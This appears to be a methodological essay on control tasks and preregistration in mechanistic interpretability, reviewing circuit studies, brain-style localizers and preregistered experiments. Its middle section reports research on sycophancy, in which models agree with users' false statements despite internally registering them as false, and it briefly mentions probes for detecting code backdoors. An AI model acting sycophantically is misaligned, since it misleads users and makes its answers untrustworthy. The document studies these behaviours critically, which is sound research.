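Only two of the tasks, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, originated outside interpretability. They consist of multiple-choice questions from school science exams, which Clark and colleagues released in 2018 to test the reasoning of AI systems. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom met at the park before Anna gave the ball to", where the answer is "Tom". Wang and colleagues used IOI in 2023 to explain how GPT-2 small works, so it originally supported a mechanistic claim, though a different one. In CopyColors, a model reads a description of some coloured objects and gives the letter of the option that names the colour of one of them. The task comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 collection of tasks for comparing interpretability methods. Li and Subramani cite no source for their addition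 and Boolean logic questions and presumably wrote them.

A task's provenance includes the source of its altered questions as well as its original ones, because both discovery methods need a version of each question with a different answer. For IOI, CopyColors and both ARC tasks, the altered versions came from the same benchmark. In CopyColors and the ARC tasks, the altered version shuffles the options so that another letter becomes correct. The science in the ARC questions stays the same, so the search picks up a difference in which letter goes with the right answer. An ARC circuit may therefore reflect how the model selects a letter more than how it answers science questions. The CopyColors circuit would then reflect much the same ability, and the RelP component circuits for CopyColors and ARC do overlap by 0.46 to 0.86.

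Half of the tasks are closely related, which lowers the average gap between the effect of ablating a task's own circuit and the effect of ablating the others. In a hypothetical example, ablating ARC Easy's own circuit lowers accuracy on ARC Easy by 60 points. Ablating the circuit for ARC Challenge or CopyColors lowers it by 55 points, and ablating any of the other three lowers it by 10. The gap is 32 points averaged over all five other circuits, but 50 points without the two related tasks.

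Li and Subramani also had a claim to defend, that the usual tests of circuits don't measure specificity. Choosing related tasks would favour that claim. But they found that component circuits also overlap between tasks with little in common, such as addition and ARC, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the main result.

### Brain-imaging stimuli and public benchmarks

Li and Subramani derived each circuit from the task it was supposed to serve. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used one set of materials to find parts of a model and another to test them. The method comes from neuroscience, where a localizer compares brain activity in two conditions that differ in their demand on one mental ability. Regions that are more active in the condition that relies more on that ability are candidates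 for supporting it.

The first localizer targets theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. It uses stories that neuroscientists published in 2011 for brain scans. In ten stories, a character has a false belief, and in ten others, a photograph or similar record is out of date. Both sets involve outdated information, but only the first set involves a character's beliefs. The second localizer targets the "multiple demand" network, a group of brain regions that become more active in many kinds of difficult task. It compares 100 hard sums, with numbers between 100 and 200, to 100 easy ones, with numbers between 1 and 20.

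Jamaa and colleagues recorded the outputs of every layer while the model read each text, and averaged them over the tokens. Each number in a layer's output is one unit. They ranked the units by the statistic

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_P - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n_P + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

where $\bar{a}_P$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are a unit's average activations in the first and second conditions, $s_P^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances, and $n_P$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of texts. They then set the top 1% of units to zero, and compared the result with zeroing the bottom 1% and with 15 random selections.

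The tests were six public benchmarks that other researchers had created for general evaluation. Eleven language models answered three sets of questions about false beliefs and one set of mathematics problems, and five vision-language models answered two sets of questions about images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters.

Zeroing the top units did not lower performance significantly more than zeroing the comparison units on any benchmark. On the mathematics problems, zeroing the bottom units lowered performance significantly more than zeroing either the top or the random units. The localizers also failed to separate arithmetic from theory of mind. On all three false-belief benchmarks, zeroing the units from the arithmetic localizer lowered accuracy more than zeroing those from the theory-of-mind localizer.

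The bottom units are a questionable control, however, because they respond more strongly to the second condition. Jamaa and colleagues treat them as the units least involved in the task, but a unit that doesn't distinguish between the conditions has a $t$ near zero. For the arithmetic localizer, the bottom units are more active during easy sums than hard ones, and they may well matter for mathematics. The random selections are a better comparison, and the top units didn't beat those either.

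The arithmetic result also has a benign explanation. If language models have anything like the multiple demand network, its units should help with difficult questions of all kinds, including questions about beliefs. Zeroing the theory-of-mind units and testing mathematics would have been a useful check, because those units shouldn't affect mathematical performance. Jamaa and colleagues report only the reverse test.

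### The earlier claim and the shared authors

The localizer method for language models came from a 2024 study by AlKhamissi, Tuckute, Bosselut and Schrimpf. According to Jamaa and colleagues, that study found units that respond to language, and ablating them seriously impaired performance on language tasks. It also reported preliminary results for theory of mind and for the arithmetic localizer. Jamaa and colleagues tested these two extensions more broadly and found no support for them.

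The two studies scored answers differently. The earlier one selected an answer by comparing the model's scores for the candidate answers. Jamaa and colleagues instead had the model write the letter of its choice, to test whether it could understand the prompt and pick an option. This made the benchmarks more uniform, since some had one-word answers and others had full sentences or formulas. But every test then also depended on the model's ability to answer with a letter, which general damage could disrupt. The studies' disagreement could therefore come from the scoring as well as from the wider set of models and benchmarks. Scoring the same ablated models both ways would show how much the scoring method affected the results.

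Jamaa and colleagues also don't repeat the result for language units under the new scoring, which would have been a natural positive control because the earlier study had reported a clear effect. Without a positive control, we can't tell whether their procedure would have detected real theory-of-mind units. This is a particular concern for the image benchmarks, where five models provide little statistical power.

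AlKhamissi and Schrimpf co-wrote both studies, so the team was not independent of the claim. The stories came from neuroscientists and the benchmarks from other AI researchers, but the arithmetic contrast came from the earlier study. The two reported evidence against extending a method they had helped develop, so a wish to protect the method can't explain the result. If the units had passed, the shared authorship would have been a stronger reason to ask for a test by someone else. Outside materials limit how far a team can fit the test to its claim, but the team still chooses the benchmarks, the scoring and the comparison units.

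### Claims that two behaviours share a circuit

When a paper claims that the same parts of a model serve two behaviours, borrowed tasks can provide a baseline for the overlap. The two behaviours should overlap strongly, and unrelated pairs of tasks should overlap less. If two behaviours share 12 of their 15 most important heads but each also shares 11 with an unrelated task, the 12 shared heads are little evidence of a special connection.

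Li and Subramani note that earlier studies of shared circuits didn't separate these cases. In one, Merullo and colleagues found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as evidence that the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks, but the shared heads might be necessary for almost any task.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes a claim of this kind about sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false statement. Pandey argues that the same heads register a false statement both when the model judges it in isolation and when a user asserts it, but that the model agrees with the user anyway. To find these heads, Pandey measured how much each head's output differs between wrong and right statements in each situation. The paper calls judging a statement in isolation "factual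 lying", although the model only has to say whether the statement is true.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks. Two random sets of 15 would share about one. Across twelve models, the two tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Pandey ran several controls, including some with unrelated tasks:

| Control | Result | Rival explanation |
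|---|---|---|
| Shuffle heads within each layer, in eight models | The real overlap was significantly larger (p < 0.0001) | Important heads cluster in the same layers |
| Zero other heads with output weights of the same size, in six models | The shared heads changed the output more, by a factor of 1.5 in Mistral 7B and 27 in Llama 3.3 70B | Heads with large weights always have large effects |
| Compare with sentiment and topic tasks | Overlap was 4 to 7 times chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks about correctness | Any two tasks share heads |
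| Remove the judgement of correctness from a factual task | Overlap in Gemma 2 2B fell from 13 heads to 5 | The tasks share subject matter |
| Compare sparse autoencoder features with a sentiment task, in Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy shared 41 of its top 100 features with factual lying and 24 with sentiment | Any two tasks share features |

Only the last three controls test whether the overlap is specific to these behaviours. They are good evidence that sycophancy has more in common with judging facts than with judging sentiment, at least in the models tested. They also suggest that much of the overlap is general, since an overlap four to seven times chance would look impressive without the comparison.

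The factors are hard to compare across models, however, because their maximum depends on the number of heads. Complete overlap would be about 14 times chance in Gemma 2 2B but 71 times chance in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Pandey acknowledges this problem and also reports the share of common heads, but not for the unrelated tasks, where only the factors are given. If those factors come from Gemma 2 2B, like the results beside them in the paper, they correspond to roughly 4 to 8 of the 15 heads, or 29% to 50%. In Phi-4, sycophancy and factual lying share only 40% of the heads. We would need the overlap with unrelated tasks in Phi-4 to know whether that is high.

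Pandey extends the claim to instructed lying, in which the prompt tells the model to assert something false, but the evidence here is weaker. The overlap between instructed lying and sycophancy is 5.5 times chance in Gemma 2 2B and 7.0 times in Gemma 2 9B, both within the range for unrelated tasks. In Qwen3-8B, the overlap is much larger, with 25 of 34 heads in common.

But the shared heads in Qwen3-8B may not be much evidence that the model detects falsehoods. Pandey also tested agreement with opinions that have no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Of the 25 heads that sycophancy and factual lying share in this model, 23 also rank at the top for opinions. Pandey points out that the activation directions for opinions and factual correctness are nearly perpendicular, and concludes that the same heads carry different information in the two cases. This is plausible,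 but then the list of heads alone can't support the claim about detecting falsehoods.

The most striking correlations in the paper have no unrelated-task control. Pandey measured the effects of 275 connections in Gemma 2 2B, both between heads and from heads to the output, on sycophancy and on factual lying. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.993. Correlations between instructed lying and the other two tasks were also above 0.97. A few connections with very large effects can produce such a correlation, and both tasks require the model to judge whether the user is correct or whether a statement is true. Connections that matter for giving any verdict could therefore explain part of the result. A suitable control would be a borrowed task in which the model judges whether a film review is positive. If the effects on that task correlated with those on sycophancy at 0.97, the 0.993 would be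 far less informative.

Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. The result is good evidence that the heads matter for resisting the user, but it shows that the model doesn't need them to judge facts, one of the two tasks they supposedly serve. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on facts was 50% before and after, but that is already chance on a true-or-false test.

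Other teams have found less in common between truth and sycophancy. Pandey reports that Ying and colleagues trained probes to detect truth, and that these probes scored only 0.59 to 0.62 at recognizing sycophancy, where 0.5 is chance. Pandey's own probes, trained on sycophancy and tested on factual lying, scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the earlier results to probes that had learned details specific to one task. A third team could test this explanation by applying both methods to the same pairs of tasks, including unrelated ones.

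The rule for comparing circuits can also determine whether they appear to be shared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from different versions of a small transformer trained on steps of formal proofs. The versions appeared to share most of their top ten heads, but many heads had equal scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule had selected the same ones. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout and sometimes close to that of random groups. The study compared versions of a model rather than tasks, but comparisons between tasks could have the same problem. An unrelated pair of tasks is a fair control only if the researcher extracts and compares its circuits by the same rules used for the pair that the claim is about.

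### Limits of borrowed tasks

A borrowed task can use the same mechanism as the target task. If a model has one set of heads for finding relevant words in a text, those heads should affect IOI, CopyColors and many other tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse could help models generalize, and that shared parts deserve study in their own right. Damage to a borrowed task is therefore evidence against a claim that the parts serve only the target task, but not against a broader claim that they retrieve information from text. A researcher has to say how broad the claim is before anyone can tell which tasks are off-target.

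It is hard to judge from their names how closely two tasks are related. ARC and CopyColors have different subjects but share an answer format and a way of altering the questions, while two benchmarks described as measuring reasoning may have little in common. Including some borrowed tasks that share the original task's format and others that share its subject would help to separate the effects of format and subject.

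Many borrowed tasks don't suit the model either. Boolean logic questions have only two possible answers, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B got 57% right, which is near chance and leaves accuracy little room to fall. IOI has the opposite problem, because all five models in Li and Subramani's study scored 100%. They also built an IOI circuit in Gemma 2 2B from sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features for each example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Pandey's sycophancy test had both problems, since Qwen3-8B agreed with the user every time and Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 3.5% of cases.

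Researchers often adapt a task to make it usable, and each change gives them some influence over the result. Jamaa and colleagues used only the simpler false-belief questions, because models do much worse at reasoning about what one person thinks another believes. They also kept only the 540 multiple-choice questions from one of the image benchmarks. Both decisions are reasonable, but a benchmark's reputation and any record of how models perform on it apply to the original version.

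Finally, a task can become less independent through use. IOI began as the subject of one circuit study and is now part of a benchmark for comparing discovery methods. A developer who adjusts a method until it performs well on IOI can no longer use IOI as an independent test of that method. Papers that take their altered questions from the same benchmark also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among papers that use separate sources.

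Model developers can also train on material that resembles popular tasks. Li and Subramani followed OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, through its training. In the final phase, which used curated data, its accuracy rose from 38% to 98% on CopyColors and from 27% to 60% on ARC Easy. They think the accuracy probably rose because the curated data emphasized material related to such tests. For a model trained this way, a public benchmark may partly measure how well the model learned the benchmark's format, even if nobody connected with the mechanistic claim helped write the benchmark.

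## Fixing the controls before the results are seen

A researcher who uses other people's control tasks still chooses which ones to use and when to stop looking for more. If she makes these choices after seeing how far the score falls on each task, she can bias the evaluation even if every task is a sound control.

### What late choices do to the numbers

In an invented example, ablating the six copying heads does only general damage. Accuracy on copying falls by 20 points, and the drops on off-target tasks are normally distributed with a mean of 20 points and a standard deviation of 6. A researcher who picks one off-target task before running the ablation will, on average, find a specificity gap of zero between copying and that task. If she tries several tasks and reports the one with the smallest drop, the expected gap grows with the number she tries.

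| Off-target tasks tried | Expected smallest drop (points) | Expected specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 9.2 |

Her report on the chosen task would be accurate. It would mislead readers only because it leaves out the other tasks.

Testing the chosen task on new questions may not remove the false gap. If the 6 points reflect real differences between tasks, the task with the smallest drop will also drop least on new questions, and the gap will reappear. New questions remove only the part of the gap that came from sampling noise. To remove the rest, she has to report every task she tried or test the claim on new tasks.

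Exclusions have a similar effect. Suppose she runs five tasks and looks for faults only in the two with the largest drops. Most off-target tasks have some fault, such as an unusual format or a slight overlap with copying, so she can truthfully cite a fault in each and exclude both. The average drop on the remaining three will be about 3.3 points too small.

Pass marks make the problem easy to express as a probability. If ten independent tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one passes is

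$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Tests on the same model usually overlap, which tends to lower this figure, but it will still be above 5%. Five tasks, each scored by two metrics, also count as ten tests.

### What a lock has to settle

She can avoid these biases by fixing her choices in advance. Eftekharizadeh partly did this by freezing the test questions, and Huang by promising a rerun on GPT-2. Interpretability has no standard template for this, but the examples above suggest that she should specify the control tasks, the exclusions, the site and strength of the intervention, the metric, the pass mark, and what she will do if a control proves unusable.

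Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, fixed most of these things in advance, and their results show how much each one can matter. They studied cases where a language model gets one plus or minus sign wrong but does the rest of the calculation correctly, using determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrals requiring integration by parts. They found late layers that push the model towards one sign, subtracted a "sign direction" from the activations there, and counted how often the written sign flipped. Their controls included a random direction of matching size, layers in the middle of the network, and solutions with correct signs.

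The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks, and kept 2,253 for testing. For each of five models, they recorded six predictions, the chosen layers and the test cases in a git commit, a dated snapshot of a project's files. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed. They added one of the 23, a steering test on Llama 3.3 70B, after the commit and labeled it exploratory.

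Committing the test cases themselves leaves less room for choice than committing a description of them. A control also needs a rule for which results would count against the claim. For Gemma 3 27B, Agarwal and colleagues withdrew the pass mark for correct solutions on the day of the commit, before measuring anything on the test cases. The edit later flipped 17 of 41 wrong minus signs in the determinants, but it also broke 70 of 93 correct ones. They report this openly and conclude that the direction represents "minus", not "error". But without a pass mark, the result could not appear on the scorecard as a failure.

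The study excluded errors where the model's preference for the written sign peaked in the first few layers, because these had no late mechanism to test. In Qwen 2.5 72B, this rule removed 48 of the 73 wrong minus signs in the test determinants. The edit flipped 6 of the remaining 25. A rule that removes two thirds of the cases could easily determine the verdict if someone chose it after seeing the results.

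**Site and strength.** According to the scorecard, the locked layers for Gemma were 55 and 58, and the test data later pointed to 58 and 60. Agarwal and colleagues blame the locked layers for Gemma's four near misses. But their main text describes 58 and 60 as the locked layers, and their results for steering at those two layers contain the same 18 flips as the one Gemma prediction that passed, so the successful test probably used a layer that wasn't locked. Steering strength also affects the results. They correctly predicted that steering would flip at most 10% of the errors in Phi-4 at the highest registered strength, but in exploratory runs that adjusted the strength for each case, it flipped about half.

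At the registered strength, steering moved Phi-4's preference by an average of 8.0 logits and Mistral Small's by 5.5, yet it flipped 4.1% of signs in Phi-4 and 57.5% in Mistral. Phi-4's preferences were much stronger to begin with. A researcher who chose the metric after seeing the results could present either model as easier to steer.

Gemma had to reach a flip rate of at least 5% to confirm that it could be steered, and Phi-4 had to stay at or below 10% to confirm that it could not. A rate of 7% would have met both pass marks. Agarwal and colleagues fixed the marks for one model at a time, using lessons from earlier models to set later marks. This is reasonable, but it makes the total of 23 hard to interpret.

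A lock should also specify the few results that decide the claim. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) registered a grid of 12,096 combinations of model, intervention, task and other settings. They evaluated 6,048 of them, because their plan allowed them to postpone two of the four tasks. If none of the interventions had any effect, about 300 of those combinations would still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Jiang and Zhang don't correct for this across the grid because, they say, their main claims rest on registered combinations. But registering every combination doesn't prevent anyone from picking the best ones later. They also made riskier, more specific predictions, including that at least three of four other measures would pick out much the same units as their own probe, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, and they report the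 failure.

### When a control proves unusable

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) made "unscoreable" a separate verdict. They trained an 11.5-million-parameter model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and later lost the rule, although the training text still supported it. Accuracy fell from 0.94 at step 925 to nearly zero by step 3,500. They then edited the training text to test whether the rule's survival depends on how often the text supports it.

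Li and Sreedhar's ledger contains 42 registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. A prediction became unscoreable if the internal measure it relied on never reached a minimum value, or if the edit damaged unrelated abilities. In one experiment, they changed the pronoun after girls' names in 64.5% of the supporting examples. All three trained copies lost the pronoun rule, as predicted, but two also became worse at choosing between "a" and "an", which the edit should not have affected, so they voided the result. Without the rule on unrelated damage, they could have counted it as a success.

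An unscoreable verdict can also protect a claim from refutation. Li and Sreedhar preregistered several results that would count as refutations. In a later experiment on the timing of the edits, the refuting result required a valid internal measure in at least two of three copies. Only one copy had it, so the refutation could not occur, as they point out. Readers need to see the unscoreable predictions in the total, because 22 passes are 65% of the scored predictions but only 52% of the registered ones.

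*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tests whether estimates of an intervention's effect lead to good choices of intervention. In one task, Qwen 2.5 7B had to recall which of three values had followed a key earlier in the text. The plan, fixed in advance, required the intact model to reach 95% accuracy. It scored 92.97%, so Erramilli stopped before looking at any attention or ablation results. The next version kept only the prompts that the intact model answered correctly by a clear margin, which were 2,612 of 3,072 new prompts. This guarantees a perfect baseline but limits the claim to prompts the model can solve. Because the new rule came before any ablation, Erramilli could not have chosen it to favour particular heads.

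Some results are usable but too imprecise for a verdict. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether models refuse requests based on a broad representation of morality or only on a signal of harm. The method patches a growing set of moral directions from one request into another and measures what share of the full effect they carry. In OLMo 3 7B, the share for moral judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.66 as the set grew, while the share for refusal levelled off at about 0.24. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share for refusal reached 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction alone. The share for judgement was 0.12 higher than the share for refusal, and the confidence interval for this difference ran from −0.04 to 0.25. Under the registered rule, which allowed a difference of 0.10, the verdict was "indeterminate". The most common reading, that Qwen's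 refusals draw on broad moral content, came up in only 44% of the statistical resamples.

Reblitz-Richardson also committed dated amendments to a public repository, each before the recalculation it permitted. An amendment can still be a response to earlier results, since the first calculation has already been done, but the date lets readers distinguish it from the original plan. Li and Sreedhar used an amendment in the same way for their timing experiment. They had already seen that adding supporting examples failed to restore the lost rule, and they registered the new test before running it. Concentrating the examples before the point of collapse also failed, in all three copies.

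Even a careful preregistration can leave terms undefined. Li and Sreedhar predicted that one edit would leave unrelated abilities unchanged "within noise", but didn't decide that this meant within 0.05 until they scored the results. The scores stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, so the choice made no practical difference. For their main experiments, they also wrote a second scoring program directly from the registered text and required it to agree with the first on artificial data before they scored the real results.

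### Who holds the lock

The same document can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on who holds it.

| Kind of lock | What it adds | What the researcher could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private git commit | A record of the plan and the order of work | Change the dates or rewrite the history before anyone sees it |
| Public repository or registry | Outsiders can see the plan before the results appear | Run the experiment secretly before registering |
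| Test materials held by outsiders | The researcher cannot try the claim on those materials first | Choose a claim or a scoring rule that is easy to satisfy |

Git takes a commit's date from the author's computer, and the author can change it, so a repository made public only when the paper appears is weaker evidence than one outsiders could read from the start. A public registry is stronger still if it keeps a dated copy that the author cannot edit. Erramilli used private commits and writes that they record the order of data access but are "not an independent preregistration".

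Secret trial runs are a realistic worry in interpretability because experiments often take little computing time and are easy to repeat. One of Li and Sreedhar's training runs took about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and all of them together took about 36 hours of processor time. A researcher could run a whole study, register the predictions that came true, and run it again. Nothing suggests that any of these researchers did so, but a dated file of predictions doesn't prove that no run came before it.

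Li and Sreedhar trained 18 more models for a later replication and committed not to evaluate them until then. This protects against accidental peeking and against adding more copies until a result looks right. But Li and Sreedhar hold these models themselves, and Agarwal and colleagues and Erramilli also kept their own test materials. An outsider could instead keep a set of control tasks secret, receive the locked code, run it once and publish every score.

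### Pilots, exploration and estimation

Researchers need to run pilots before registering a study, because they have to measure the intact model on a control task to know whether the task is usable. The danger comes from pilots that include the intervention under test. Critics of registration often complain that researchers can use pilots to register only what they already expect to find, and these pilots make that possible.

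Another *ObserverBench* task was to choose a set of heads in GPT-2 whose ablation would reduce the model's preference for the right name by a target amount. Erramilli tried three targets in a pilot, then ran the confirmation with a target of one logit, the only one at which the new selection method had done better than both an older method and doing nothing. In the confirmation, the new method's error was 10.9% smaller than that of doing nothing. A later analysis on the same prompts found that its error was 46.2% larger than that of doing nothing for a target of 0.5 logits, and 28.6% smaller for a target of 1.5. The confirmed result is sound for one logit, but using the pilot to choose the target left the method's failure at 0.5 out of the confirmation. Erramilli discloses this choice, so readers can allow for it. A stricter rule would limit pilots to the intact model and unrelated interventions.

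Strict plans could also discourage exploration, and researchers think of some of the best controls late. In an earlier round of the GPT-2 task, every available choice ablated at least four heads. The new method beat its rivals with an average error of 0.833, but ablating nothing would have had an error of 0.750. Erramilli reported this as a limitation and added "do nothing" to the choices in the confirmation. Registration allows such additions as long as researchers label them as late and, if the claim depends on them, test them again on new data. Late controls deserve more trust when they count against a claim than when they support it, because the researcher had less reason to look for them.

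The objection I find most convincing is that pass marks discard information. In the sign-error study, Agarwal and colleagues also ablated several layers together. In Mistral, this moved the model's preference away from the wrong sign by an average of 0.317 logits, and the prediction passed because the mark was 0.30. In Gemma, the average was larger, at 1.235 logits, but the prediction narrowly failed because the mark was 1.5. Readers would learn more from the two estimates and their uncertainty than from the words "confirmed" and "near miss".

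But estimates also need their methods fixed in advance. In the invented example, choosing the smallest of five drops inflates the estimated gap by 7 points, whether or not anyone compares it with a pass mark. A researcher who prefers estimation can fix the list of controls, the formula that combines them and the method for calculating the uncertainty, and leave out the pass mark unless someone has to make a decision based on the result.

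### Predictions for a model that nobody has yet

One proposal for preventing secret trial runs is to register predictions for an unreleased model, since a researcher without early access cannot have tested the claim on it. Erramilli came fairly close with Qwen 3.5 9B, by fixing a design after seeing results from two older models but before looking at any from the new one. The test compared probes that detect hidden backdoors in computer code. The older Qwen model's ranking of probes did not carry over to the new one. The best probe read activations from a neutral prompt in Qwen 2.5, but from a prompt that asked the model for a verdict in Qwen 3.5.

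The proposal has practical difficulties. The researcher doesn't know how many layers or heads the new model will have, so she has to specify in advance a procedure for finding the parts instead of a list of them. She also can't measure the control tasks' baselines yet, so she could register an ordered list of 20 tasks and commit to using the first five on which the intact model scores between 60% and 85%. The developer's own staff could still run trials before release. The method also can't test a claim about six particular heads in GPT-2 unless the researcher expects similar heads to appear in the new model.

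### A biased control stays biased

Fixing a control in advance does not make a bad control better. If a researcher registers five off-target tasks that the intact model solves 99% of the time, general damage will still look specific to the target task, and she will pass her own test. In the sign-error study, the matched random direction flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs, so it was easy to beat even though it was fixed in advance. The correct solutions were a much more demanding comparison because the edit often broke them.

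Li and Sreedhar committed to a faulty measure before seeing the results. Their program for counting how often the training text supports a rule recognized only names that the model stores as a single token. The girls' names in the web text were each stored as several tokens, so the program found no supporting examples for them. Both predictions based on these counts failed. Li and Sreedhar kept the failures on record and left a different counting method to be tested in the planned replication.

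## Splitting the controls by origin and reaching a verdict

Once a researcher has locked her list of controls, she still has to turn several drops in score into one verdict. The simplest way is to average them, but then a task that she wrote to test this claim counts as much as one that strangers wrote years ago for another purpose. She could instead keep the two kinds apart:

1. Label each control with its maker, its date and its purpose.
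2. Calculate the specificity gap (here, the drop on the target task minus the average drop on the off-target tasks) separately for her own controls and for the independent ones.
3. Let the claim stand only if the gap for the independent controls reaches a pass mark that she fixed beforehand.

Interpretability has no established standard of this kind. The procedure is a proposal that follows from the problems described so far, and the numbers in the worked example are invented.

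### What the labels contain

*M4Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with hospital records, dates and explains its control tasks in much this way. It tests whether written procedures help the agents, and one control supplies a decoy procedure instead. The list of ten tasks for this control entered the project's repository on 2 May 2026, one day before the first control run. They were chosen because the procedures had helped most on them in an April trial, so a difference was most likely to show there. Readers can therefore see that the tasks are good for detecting a difference but are not a typical sample, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other tasks.

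A label also has to identify the original source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied mathematics questions generated from templates, which came from 100 school problems. Qiu first divided the templates into two sets separately at each difficulty level, so that no template was in both. But each problem had templates at two or three levels, so between 28 and 37 of the original problems ended up in both sets. Redoing the split by original problem barely changed the main result, though Qiu could not have known that without checking. Two off-target tasks from different benchmarks could overlap in the same way if both benchmarks reuse an older dataset.

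Some controls have mixed origins, such as a borrowed task whose questions the researcher rewrote. The cautious choice is to count these as her own and to label every control before she sees any drops.

### A worked example

Suppose the researcher ablates her six copying heads, and accuracy on copying falls by 30 points. She has eight off-target controls, four she wrote herself and four written by people unconnected with her claim. Her pass mark is a gap of 10 points.

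| Controls | Drops (points) | Average drop | Specificity gap | Reaches 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| Independent | 24, 28, 20, 32 | 26 | 4 | No |
| All eight pooled | All of the above | 15.5 | 14.5 | Yes |

The pooled test passes, but the independent test fails. A reader who saw only the pooled gap of 14.5 would not suspect that ablating the heads damages the outside tasks nearly as much as it damages copying.

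The pooled gap also depends on how many controls of each kind there are. With $n_o$ own controls, $n_i$ independent ones, and gaps $G_o$ and $G_i$, it is

$$G_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{n_o G_o + n_i G_i}{n_o + n_i}.$$

If she writes four more controls that also drop by 5 points on average, the pooled gap rises to 18, although she has learned nothing new about the outside tasks. Even two controls of her own would have lifted it over the mark, to 11. Writing one's own controls is often easier than finding suitable ones elsewhere, so a conscientious researcher who keeps adding them will push the pooled gap towards 25 without intending to. Giving the two groups equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because the result is 14.5, which is still over the mark.

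In *NoeVera*, Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) made a similar split when evaluating an AI agent that advises on how to run language models efficiently. Of the 48 tasks in their main test, they sealed 33 before freezing the agent and its competitors, and three outside researchers wrote the other 15 after the freeze. On a scale from 0 to 1, NoeVera beat a general-purpose agent with the same simulator by 0.18 overall. On the outside researchers' tasks alone, its lead was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.20.

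The overall figure includes the outsiders' tasks, so the lead on the sealed tasks must have been larger, roughly 0.20 judging by the number of tasks in each group. The claim therefore holds on the independent tasks, with a somewhat smaller effect. The difference between 0.20 and 0.14 could easily be chance, since the score leaves out one of the benchmark's three sections and includes only nine of the outsiders' tasks. The outsiders' tasks also differ from the others in authorship and date, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters. The study is a precedent for the split but not for the whole procedure, because the agent should do well on these tasks, whereas controls are tasks on which an effect should be absent.

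### When the two groups disagree

Each group can pass or fail, which gives four combinations.

| Own controls | Independent controls | Verdict on the claim | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Stands for the kinds of task tested | How far it extends to other tasks |
| Fail | Fail | Not established | Whether the heads matter for language in general |
| Pass | Fail | Not established | Whether her own controls were insensitive, or the outside tasks share the mechanism |
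| Fail | Pass | Stands provisionally | Whether the outside tasks were insensitive, or her own controls share the mechanism |

If both groups of controls pass but with different gaps, the gap from the independent controls is safer to quote. If only her own controls pass, that should not be enough to uphold the claim. Eftekharizadeh applied a similar rule to two measures of an intervention's effect, one based on next-word probabilities and the other on the written explanation. The measures were to be read in a fixed order, and a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on the other.

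In the worked example, only her own controls pass. One explanation is that these controls were insensitive, perhaps because they had little headroom, and that the six heads matter for most tasks. The other is that her controls were sound but the outside tasks also require copying, a common problem with borrowed tasks.

To tell these explanations apart, she can ablate heads that have no known connection with copying and measure how all eight controls respond. She should choose heads whose ablation changes the model's output on ordinary text about as much as ablating the six does, because randomly chosen heads may disturb the model too little, as they did in Huang's study. Suppose the unrelated ablation lowers the independent controls by 22 points on average and her own by 4. Then her controls hardly respond to anything, and their 5-point drop is no evidence that the six heads are specific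 to copying. If it instead lowers both groups by about 20 points, her controls are able to fall, so their 5-point drop is some evidence that the six heads are specific, and the independent controls probably do share the mechanism.

Li and Subramani describe a further measurement that could confirm this. They separate the parts of a task's circuit that are unique to it from the parts it shares with other tasks' circuits. They then ablate the unique parts, record the drop on the task and on the other tasks, and compare it with the effect of ablating a control set. The researcher could search for the heads that each outside task relies on and divide her six heads the same way. If ablating the two heads that appear in no other circuit harms only copying, she has grounds for a narrower claim about those two. If ablating the shared heads causes most of the damage on every task, a broader claim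 may be right, such as that the heads retrieve words from earlier text.

Neither finding changes the verdict on the original claim. Both lead to new claims, and she needs new independent controls to test them because she has already seen the results on these eight.

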